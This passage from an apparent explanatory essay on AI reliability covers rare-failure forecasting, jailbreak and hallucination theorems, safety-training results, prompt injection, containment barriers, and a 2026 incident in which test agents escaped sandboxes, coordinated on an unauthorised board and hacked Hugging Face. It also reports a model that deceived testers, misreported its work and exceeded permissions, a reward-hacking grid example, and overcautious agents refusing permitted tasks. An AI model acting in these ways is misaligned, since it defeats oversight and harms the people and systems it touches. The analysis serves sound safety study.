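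The group's general plan is to approximate the spread of values in the network's first layer, use that to calculate the spread in the next layer, and continue to the output. However, an approximation chosen to fit typical inputs may be badly wrong in the tail. When the group described the plan, it acknowledged that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling. But it argues that rough estimates could be enough, because to detect a deceptive system, researchers would only need to notice that it would deliberately cause harm under some conditions.

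Wu and Hilton tested a simple method of this kind. They recorded a model's last internal state for many inputs, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combined the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to contain a one-in-a-billion event that none of the inputs triggered. The method treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events.

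Parulekar and Liu's method splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of the model's internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion, although no stage needs more than a few thousand states. But the method varies the states using a fitted approximation of how the model behaves, and any error in that approximation carries over into the estimate.

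When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than Wu and Hilton's on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer may prefer overestimates when deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but may not when deciding which of many warnings to investigate.

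### Extrapolating from near-failures

Deliberately provoking severe failures can be dangerous, even in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate the rate of such failures without provoking them. They score each test input by how close it came to causing a failure, count how often inputs exceed each score, and extrapolate to scores that no test reached.

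For many distributions, the logarithm of the frequency with which inputs exceed a score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. Suppose one input in 100 scores above 4 and one in 1,000 scores above 6. In powers of ten, these frequencies are −2 and −3, so each increase of 2 in the score makes an input ten times rarer. The line is

log₁₀(share of inputs above score s) = −s/2.

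A developer can estimate a failure rate from about 1,000 tests in which nothing failed. If extrapolating from the test scores predicts that one input in a million will score above 12, and failure begins at 12, the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

Small errors in the data cause larger errors in the prediction as the line is extended further. If the second measurement had been 5.5 instead of 6, the line would predict a score above 12 for only one input in about 21 million.

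In their experiments, Jones and colleagues use prompts as the inputs and give each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the model responds to it with a particular harmful output. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. The table shows a made-up example using this score, where a developer has measured the first two rows and predicted the rest.

| Share of prompts at least this dangerous | Chance of a harmful output from such a prompt |
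|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (predicted) | at least 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 (predicted) | at least 18% |
| 1 in a million (predicted) | at least 42% |

Each step down the table replaces the probability with its square root. A thousand test prompts would probably produce no harmful output, but the worst of a million prompts is forecast to produce a harmful output nearly half the time. The method covers both rare inputs and rare outputs because it scores each prompt by the chance that a random answer to it is harmful.

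Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000 others, and compared each forecast with the actual value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

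They checked extrapolations to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. They think the same line could be extended to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked it that far. To forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion, the line would have to hold over a millionfold increase.

### Why the forecasts can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the error of such a forecast into three main parts. One is random noise from which inputs happened to be in the test set. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and it tends to make forecasts too high when the points are plotted in the usual way.

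Another part of the error comes from fitting a straight line to a relationship that curves. In the example with scores of 4 and 6, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2 to the score. If the next three increases added 2.5, 3 and 3.5 instead, one input in a million would score above 15, and scores above 12 would be far more common than the line predicts. If the steps shrank, the line would overestimate how common high scores are.

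The remaining part arises when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose one input in 100,000 belongs to a kind that always scores above 12. A test set of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none of them, so the line probably stays where it was. But scores above 12 are now about 11 times as common as the line predicts. The missing inputs have the same effect as the black ice in importance sampling.

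Schwarzer and Niekum found that this matters in practice. They took prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were labeled toxic in a dataset, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. Jones and colleagues probably got better results partly because they generated all the prompts for each substance from a single instruction, whereas real users write many different kinds.

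### Training models to fail predictably

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They use the small set to forecast the highest risk scores in the larger one, then adjust the model to reduce the error. Their main method ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising an input's risk score.

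That safeguard is necessary because failures can be predictable and still frequent. In one run without it, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

In the main experiment, a model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the others, so a test set of 44 usually contained none. Training the model for predictability reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or the error itself about eightfold. Training it simply to leak less reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, ordinary training for higher rewards improved the forecast about as much as training for predictability did.

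The result in the password game is less useful than it looks, because both kinds of training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and nobody needs an accurate forecast of a risk that small.

A gentler version of the method, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better test. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, roughly halving the error itself. On the toxic prompts, forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets kept out of training. The gentler version did not wreck the models' replies, as an earlier attempt on these prompts had.

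Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion weights and tested them only on the kinds of input used in training. Their experiments therefore show that a model can become more predictable on known kinds of input. A model trained this way could still fail unpredictably on kinds missing from the training set.

### Undefined failures, new inputs and adversaries

Estimating a failure rate requires first defining the failure. A definition that is easy to measure may leave out much of the harm, and a harm that nobody has thought of is not measured at all. The risk score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled longer replies from one untrained model, it leaked the password in 388 of 8,064, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token. The trained version did not leak it in any of the sampled replies. The Alignment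 Research Center's plan requires a program that recognises catastrophic actions in general, and the group says that it does not yet know how to build one.

An estimate also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test inputs from past use or a small trial release, but people find new uses for a system, especially as it becomes more capable. If one input in a million is of a new kind that always causes a failure, a system with a billion uses a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Hardly any statistical comparison of test inputs with real ones would detect so small a difference. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores.

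The estimates are least informative when someone is trying to cause the failure. If one prompt in a billion makes a chatbot fail, the rate in ordinary use is one in a billion, but an attacker who has found that prompt can use it every time. Yang and colleagues' method can estimate how often a known attack would succeed, but it does not look for new attacks. As a partial solution, the Alignment Research Center suggests treating the attackers' search as the source of the inputs and estimating its chance of finding a prompt that works. This estimate would cover attackers who search in the same way and with about the same effort as the modelled search, but not an attacker who invents a better method.

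## Has training removed any kind of failure from language models?

Developers mostly try to prevent failures in language models by training the models further after they have learned to predict text. They train a model on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer. This safety training has made many failures rarer, but it is hard to show that it has removed any of them.

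A language model gives every possible token some probability, so almost no reply is strictly impossible, but the probability of a reply can be too small to matter. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful reply to a given prompt has a one-in-100 chance, the model will write the whole reply about once in 10^100 attempts. Developers can also make the software ignore unlikely tokens, which brings the probability of that reply to exactly zero for that prompt.

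The number of possible prompts is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A reply that is practically impossible after one prompt may be likely after another. Ordinary users type only a tiny fraction of these prompts, but some people deliberately search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safety training.

### How a prompt can bring back a rare behaviour

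*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues that if training leaves an unwanted behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can make it likely. The paper treats the model as a mixture of a bad source of text, which has a small share α and produces the unwanted behaviour, and a good source, which makes up the rest.

A prompt changes the odds between the two sources just as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If a sentence is 100 times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one, it multiplies the odds of the bad source by 100. The table shows how quickly the odds grow when every sentence of the prompt has that effect.

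| Sentences in the prompt | Chance of the bad source, α = 1 in a billion | Chance of the bad source, α = 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 4 | 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 91% | 1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 7 | near 100% | 99% |

Making the behaviour 1,000 times rarer lengthens the necessary prompt by only a sentence and a half. In general, the theorem guarantees that a prompt of

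(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences is enough. Here β measures how strongly an average sentence favours the bad source (ln 100, or about 4.6, in the table), and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad source.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer starts every conversation with instructions to behave well, the necessary prompt grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own good replies are evidence for the good source, so the user has to write more. If the software generates 100 replies and returns the best one, the prompt in the table has to be one sentence longer.

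Researchers tested the idea on a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, then gave text written by the copy to the original. Their fitted curve predicted that the original would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, which is about when it did. Instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

Safety training may also partly undermine itself. In the experiment, the estimate of β was about five times as high for the safety-trained model as for the version without that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training made the bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. Suppose it reduced α from one in 1,000 to one in a billion and multiplied β by five. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the prompt needed to trigger the behaviour would then be 40% shorter than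 before the training.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a bad source that keeps behaving badly after every prompt and differs measurably from the good source. A model can have a positive probability of behaving badly without meeting this assumption. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of including an insult in each sentence, whatever came before. No prompt can make an insult more likely, and the theorem does not apply to this model.

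Whether real models contain such a source is an empirical question. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that something similar exists for at least one trait, but the disagreeable copy was a stand-in, because nobody knows how to extract the real source. Developers might also train a model so that bad text from a user does not make its replies worse. If they succeeded completely, the theorem's conditions would no longer hold.

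The theorem also allows prompts of any length. A length limit could protect a model in principle, but with a limit of 1,000 sentences, the model in the table would be safe only if α were well below 10^−2000.

A filter outside the model changes the problem more than software that returns the best of 100 replies, because the filter can return nothing when all the replies are bad. Suppose a prompt makes the model produce a forbidden answer every time, and a separate filter misses one such answer in 1,000. The system then fails one time in 1,000, and making the prompt longer doesn't raise that rate unless it also affects the filter. So the theorem by itself doesn't show that a filtered system must fail.

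If the filter is another learned model, it may have its own weaknesses, and an attacker can search for answers that it misses. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A simple rule can do better when the failure is simple enough. For example, a program that deletes every digit from the model's replies makes it impossible to send users a phone number in digits, but the model could still spell one out in words.

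### False statements and the option of not answering

Another well-known impossibility result concerns hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often some models hallucinate. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from other facts.

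Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of those birthdays appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about birthdays that are not in the training text. A calibrated model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, generates each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text, so about 20% of its birthday statements must also be about birthdays that are not in the training text. It can get these dates right only by chance, about 1 time in 365, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

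In symbols, with high probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections are small when there is a lot of training text and false statements far outnumber true ones. The result also requires that no unseen fact be much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework treats a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce, and has no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

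Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their limit does not imply that a model will invent book titles, which usually appear many times in the training text, or make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. Further training can also reduce hallucinations by making the model less calibrated.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It compares writing with a simpler task, in which the model has to tell valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this task, minus two correction terms that are usually small. When those terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements will get at least about 20% of what it writes wrong.

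This lower limit applies to models that imitate their training text well. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free text. Both imitate their training text poorly, so the correction for miscalibration is large and the limit no longer implies any errors.

Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist after further training partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model guesses 365 birthdays it doesn't know, it gains one point on average and makes 364 false statements, while a model that declines gains nothing. If tests deducted even a hundredth of a point for each wrong answer, declining would score higher.

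Both impossibility results depend on what the system is allowed to do. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to a model that must continue the text, but a filter can stop the output. Kalai and Vempala's limit applies to a model that must imitate how often facts occur, which a model doesn't have to do if it can decline to answer. However, a filter may block harmless answers, and a model that declines too often is not very useful.

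A model also has to detect when it lacks the answer to a question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Hallucinations about arbitrary facts are avoidable in principle, because a model can decline to answer, but permission to decline did not prevent them here.

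### What safety training has achieved

Paul Christiano suggested using an adversary to find situations that make an agent fail. He also proposed an early project to make this kind of adversarial training reliable enough for high stakes, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, funded it. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) credits contractors with many months of labelling text and writing examples meant to cause failures. The team also held a party to collect more of these examples.

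AI systems have since taken over much of the work of reducing failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an automated agent that lowered the rates of several failures, including sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong) and one kind of jailbreak.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods against ten kinds of failure. For each kind, five copies of Claude proposed methods, tried each one by training a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared their scores. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

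They measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed, averaged over several tests.

| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
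| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

No failure rate fell to zero on this measure. If a model originally failed half the items on a test, closing 96% of the gap would leave it failing 2%, and closing 26% would leave it failing 37%.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that a failure was gone. The tests averaged about 200 examples, and by the rule of three, 200 examples without a failure only support a failure rate below 1.5%. The researchers also chose models that failed often, scoring below 90% on every test, so that they could measure improvement. The study therefore provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

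For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model even on a test that Claude had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the reported scores are somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Some abilities may also have declined. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general abilities could not reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

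In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures at once, because fixing one can make another worse. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit that tries to provoke the failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The released model therefore still had room to improve on known problems, though these scores don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

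### Can prompt injection be fully prevented?

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read. For example, a job applicant might add hidden text to a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the application.

Web developers solved a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary data. They send the commands and the data to the database separately, so the database can never treat the data as a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

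David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) why the same solution may not work for language models. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next, so there is no built-in boundary between them to enforce. Developers can mark some text as data and train the model to ignore any instructions in it, but the model may still follow them. Blocking known attack phrases also fails, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

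He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully prevented and that some risk will remain. He advises organisations to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, and suggests not using a language model where that risk is unacceptable.

This is a judgment about how current models work and doesn't prove that every future model must have the same weakness. It fits the August 2026 results, in which the best training method closed 79% of the gap. David C also recommends ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. If a model reading strangers' emails has no access to a payment tool, no email can make it send a payment, though a hidden instruction can still distort its summary of the email. The designers have eliminated one consequence of prompt injection without removing the failure from the model.

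### Do new models keep the improvements?

Even if training removed a failure from one model, the failure could return in the next, which may be trained from a different starting model, on different data and with different rewards.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in the company's tests than the previous model did. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what it had permission to do, without checking with the user first.

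Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had improved in another way. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". This improvement and the decline could be connected, because a model that learns to keep going when it meets obstacles may also learn to exceed its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the two were difficult to balance, but the company had not yet established what caused the decline.

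The case is clear evidence that a newer model can be worse on some safety measures. It does not show that a failure came back after OpenAI eliminated it, since nobody claimed the previous model was free of deception. The press reports give no failure rates, so the size of the decline is unknown. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release.

Other improvements have lasted. After investigating security incidents caused by its own models, Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time. It thinks changes in training were responsible. But its pre-release checks had not detected problems this severe, so it added tests for them. A developer can therefore see improvement in a behaviour it measures and still miss a serious failure.

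### Too many failures to list

Even if developers could remove any failure they identified, they would have to identify it first. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that identifying failures first becomes impossible when a sufficiently capable AI pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes. They accept that developers can usually correct the goal to exclude any particular bad result, but say the AI may find another that the correction does not cover.

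One example is an AI that manages an electricity grid's software. Its developers reward it for few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI raises the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both measures improve while the danger of a catastrophic blackout grows. An AI that acted at random would be much safer, because it would rarely get a software change accepted.

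The paper's main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe goal must contain:

information needed ≥ D / a.

Here D increases as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about any given outcome. If a is small, the AI is unlikely to be able to bring about any particular acceptable outcome, so the goal must identify many alternatives.

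This minimum depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In a simple version of the model, suppose one outcome in a million is acceptable, the designer wants an acceptable result half the time, and a is one in a billion. D is then about 9 bits, and the goal needs at least 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte, which developers could supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding AI might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

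The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences are much more structured, since a person who objects to one blackout will object to most others. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that grouping does not help much if similar outcomes are possible in the same environments. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. This is the weakest part of the argument, because learning one value can reveal many others, just as one repair can fix many kinds of failure and so make a heavy tail of rare failures manageable.

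Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, an AI with limited capabilities can do better than an uninformed one even when its goal contains little information. Developers already impose a similar limit by penalising models during training for moving too far from an earlier version. The risk also depends on the goal staying fixed. The researchers suggest that an AI could keep learning people's preferences as it works, which would let people correct its goal if they survive its mistakes and can still intervene.

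## If some failures remain, can their damage be limited?

People can correct a system after a failure only if the damage leaves them able to. That often depends on barriers, the safeguards between a failure and the harm it could cause. At Three Mile Island, a thick concrete building kept in nearly all the radioactive material from the melted core. The reactor at Chernobyl had no such building, and its accident contaminated large parts of Europe. The comparison isn't exact, because the explosion at Chernobyl might have burst a containment building too. Still, a failure becomes a catastrophe only if nothing contains it, so barriers might prevent catastrophes even when failures still happen.

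### Barriers and shared causes

Suppose an AI agent attempts something dangerous ten times a year. Isolation from the internet fails to stop it one time in 100. A monitor that halts the agent automatically fails one time in 20, and limits on what the agent can access fail one time in ten. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000,

so an attempt does harm about once in 2,000 years, although none of the barriers is especially good.

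Now suppose that a single cause, such as a setting that treats certain jobs as harmless tests, sometimes disables all three barriers. If this happens in a fraction c of attempts, the chance of harm per attempt becomes c + (1 − c)/20,000. The table also shows the effect of adding a fourth barrier that fails one time in ten.

| Share of attempts on which one cause disables the three barriers | Years between harms, three barriers | With a fourth barrier that the same cause disables | With a fourth barrier that it doesn't affect |
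|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 100 | 950 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

If a shared cause makes all the barriers fail even once in 100 attempts, it accounts for nearly all the risk, and adding another barrier of the same kind barely reduces it. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded nearly all the plant's backup generators, so more generators in the same basements would not have helped.

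Shared causes can be hard to find in advance. David Woods of Ohio State University, a founder of resilience engineering, describes a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in his December 2025 talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. In some of them, hidden connections between automated systems had effectively turned backups into a single point of failure. He also points to the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which one breakdown at the cloud provider disrupted many seemingly unrelated services.

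### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

Engineers design barriers against dangers they foresee, while resilience engineering deals with how systems cope with surprises. Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he uses "graceful extensibility" for the opposite quality, a system's ability to handle more than it normally does when surprised. For example, an emergency department has this ability if its staff can call in colleagues, postpone routine work and open another ward after a bus crash.

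A system is saturated when current demands use all of its capacity to respond. The simplest model of a queue shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose patients arrive at random and one doctor sees each of them for a random length of time that averages ten minutes.

| Share of the doctor's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
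| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 100% or more | grows without limit |

Raising the doctor's workload from 50% to 80% of capacity adds half an hour to the wait, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds more than an hour and a half. A manager who looks only at how many patients the doctor treats would see steady improvement until the system collapsed.

Woods argues that every system has limits because its resources are finite, and that it will meet events beyond those limits because conditions keep changing. Extra resources move the limits but don't remove them. A hospital ward, team or controller near its limit therefore needs neighbours that are able to lend it capacity, and willing to do so even when they are under pressure themselves.

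He describes three ways this can fail. A system may respond too slowly to keep up with a spreading problem. Its parts may work against one another, as when an intensive care unit protects its free beds by refusing patients, which fills up the emergency department. Or its managers may hold on to an outdated view of the danger. His example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Under pressure to keep its schedule, NASA had discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

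The main way to limit the damage is practice. Some internet companies deliberately break parts of their running services to learn how staff detect and contain the damage, then study every outage without blaming anyone. The skills carry over to the next failure, even though it will probably be different.

In the 2025 talk, Woods applies these ideas to AI agents. He repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, whose actions suit their model of the world even when the real world is different. Giving such agents more authority makes their mistakes do more damage. He wants developers to test how well people and agents work together during disruptions, show people what the agents will do next, and make agents adapt before they reach saturation. He also cites a study in which an AI's explanations of its advice did not improve how well people and the AI performed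 together.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility is partly circular. He defines graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, and brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. Analysts can therefore explain any collapse afterwards by saying the system could not stretch far enough. The claim that every system will eventually meet a surprise beyond its limits is also almost impossible to refute, because it includes no date.

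The claims about saturation are easier to test. Researchers could measure the spare capacity of many hospitals, predict which would get into trouble first in the next flu season, and then check the predictions. Woods's evidence is mostly case studies of organisations that adapted well or collapsed. These show that the patterns occur but, like the early studies of aircraft carriers, can't show how often the same habits fail. The eighteen aviation cases have a similar weakness. Researchers chose them because something had gone wrong, so they leave out the flights that automation saved.

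Andrew Hopkins has argued that resilience engineering largely repeats high-reliability theory under another name. Nancy Leveson objects that Safety-II, a closely related school, relies too much on people's ability to adapt. Adaptation can cause accidents as well as prevent them, and she would rather engineers remove hazards through design. Her objection is strongest for hazards that engineers already know about. For unknown hazards, spare capacity and practice may be the only preparation available.

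### Narrower use and reversible actions

An operator can limit damage by using a system less widely. If a robotaxi fleet drives 5% of its miles in heavy rain and those miles carry half of its risk, staying off the road in heavy rain halves the risk and loses only 5% of the miles. The cars still need a safe way to stop if heavy rain starts mid-trip. Perrow's proposal to abandon some technologies is the extreme case of limiting use.

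Another option is to make the failure milder. The energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so a car limited to 30 km/h hits a pedestrian with 36% of the energy it would have at 50 km/h. The lower speed can save the pedestrian's life even if the car's software makes the same mistake.

Making a software agent's actions reversible can limit the damage from its mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong record once in 10,000 deletions. If the system keeps deleted records for 30 days and staff notice 95% of the mistakes in that time, the company permanently loses a record only once in 200,000 deletions. This depends on someone noticing the mistake, and it doesn't work for a payment that has left the bank or a message that someone has read.

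### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can refuse to take an irreversible action until certain conditions hold. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this informed abstention. The agent pauses if it lacks necessary information, cannot confirm the current state, or has no clear permission. It then says what is missing and asks, checks again, or hands over to a person. Most tests of agents reward only finished tasks, which discourages such pauses. Some give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

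The researchers tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. The right response was to stop on the 120 hazardous tasks, while on the 24 permitted tasks the user had given everything needed, including permission. They compared agents with no rule about stopping, agents with such a rule in their instructions, and agents whose actions had to pass through separate software that enforced it. Each cell of the table gives the share of hazardous tasks on which the agent stopped, followed by the share of permitted tasks it completed.

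| Model | No rule | Rule in the instructions | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Telling the models to be careful made some agents nearly useless. GPT-4o, for example, completed only one of the 24 permitted tasks. For most models, enforcing the rule outside the model improved both safety and usefulness compared with telling them to be careful, although Llama completed fewer permitted tasks than it had without any rule.

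These figures are rough because there were few permitted tasks and the researchers generated all 144 tasks from 24 originals. The enforced rule still missed about a tenth of the hazardous tasks, though Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think the agent declined many of these itself and so never reached the software. The software used GPT-4o to judge whether the user had given permission. When the agent was also GPT-4o, both could have made the same mistakes, but that agent did no worse than the others in this test.

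### When the person can't help

Robotaxi companies use remote assistants as a fallback for situations their cars cannot handle. Koopman sets out four conditions for this to be safe. The car must detect that it needs help, which is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must understand what has happened, including things no longer in view, such as whether a pedestrian fell or the car hit her. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Finally, the assistant must rarely be wrong, because a car that needs help to identify the colour of a traffic light can't correct a wrong answer. The assistant's error in Austin violated the last condition.

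The fallback fails if any of the four conditions fails, whereas a set of independent barriers fails only if all of them do. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the fallback works about 81% of the time. If each holds 99% of the time, it still fails about once in 25 requests.

Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. A car at 50 km/h covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds, so relying on the assistant as a fallback works only if the vehicle can first stop somewhere safe, which a pilotless aircraft usually can't do.

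Remote assistance can also be overwhelmed. Suppose 25 assistants, each taking two minutes per request, are enough for a fleet on an ordinary day. If a power cut darkens the traffic lights and 300 cars need help at once, the assistants will take 24 minutes to answer them all, and the waiting cars may block streets that fire engines need. Similarly, Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo said that a spike in requests for confirmation had contributed to the delays. The company had in effect planned for requests to arrive separately, which they did not do when the power cut affected many cars at once.

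### The containment failures of 2026

The best-documented failure to contain AI agents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to be confined to a sandbox, an isolated computer without open internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past the isolation, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

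*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days and that agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the board. The three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour.

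Isolation was the only barrier the agents had to get past, because OpenAI had not applied its public products' safeguards to these tests or run the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant that access was, and the tests resumed. An alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Classifying the work as an internal test had removed several barriers at once, like the shared cause in the table.

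The large number of agents made this worse. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 70% chance that at least one does. If the agents work separately, only those that find the way out can use it, but if they share their discoveries, all of them can.

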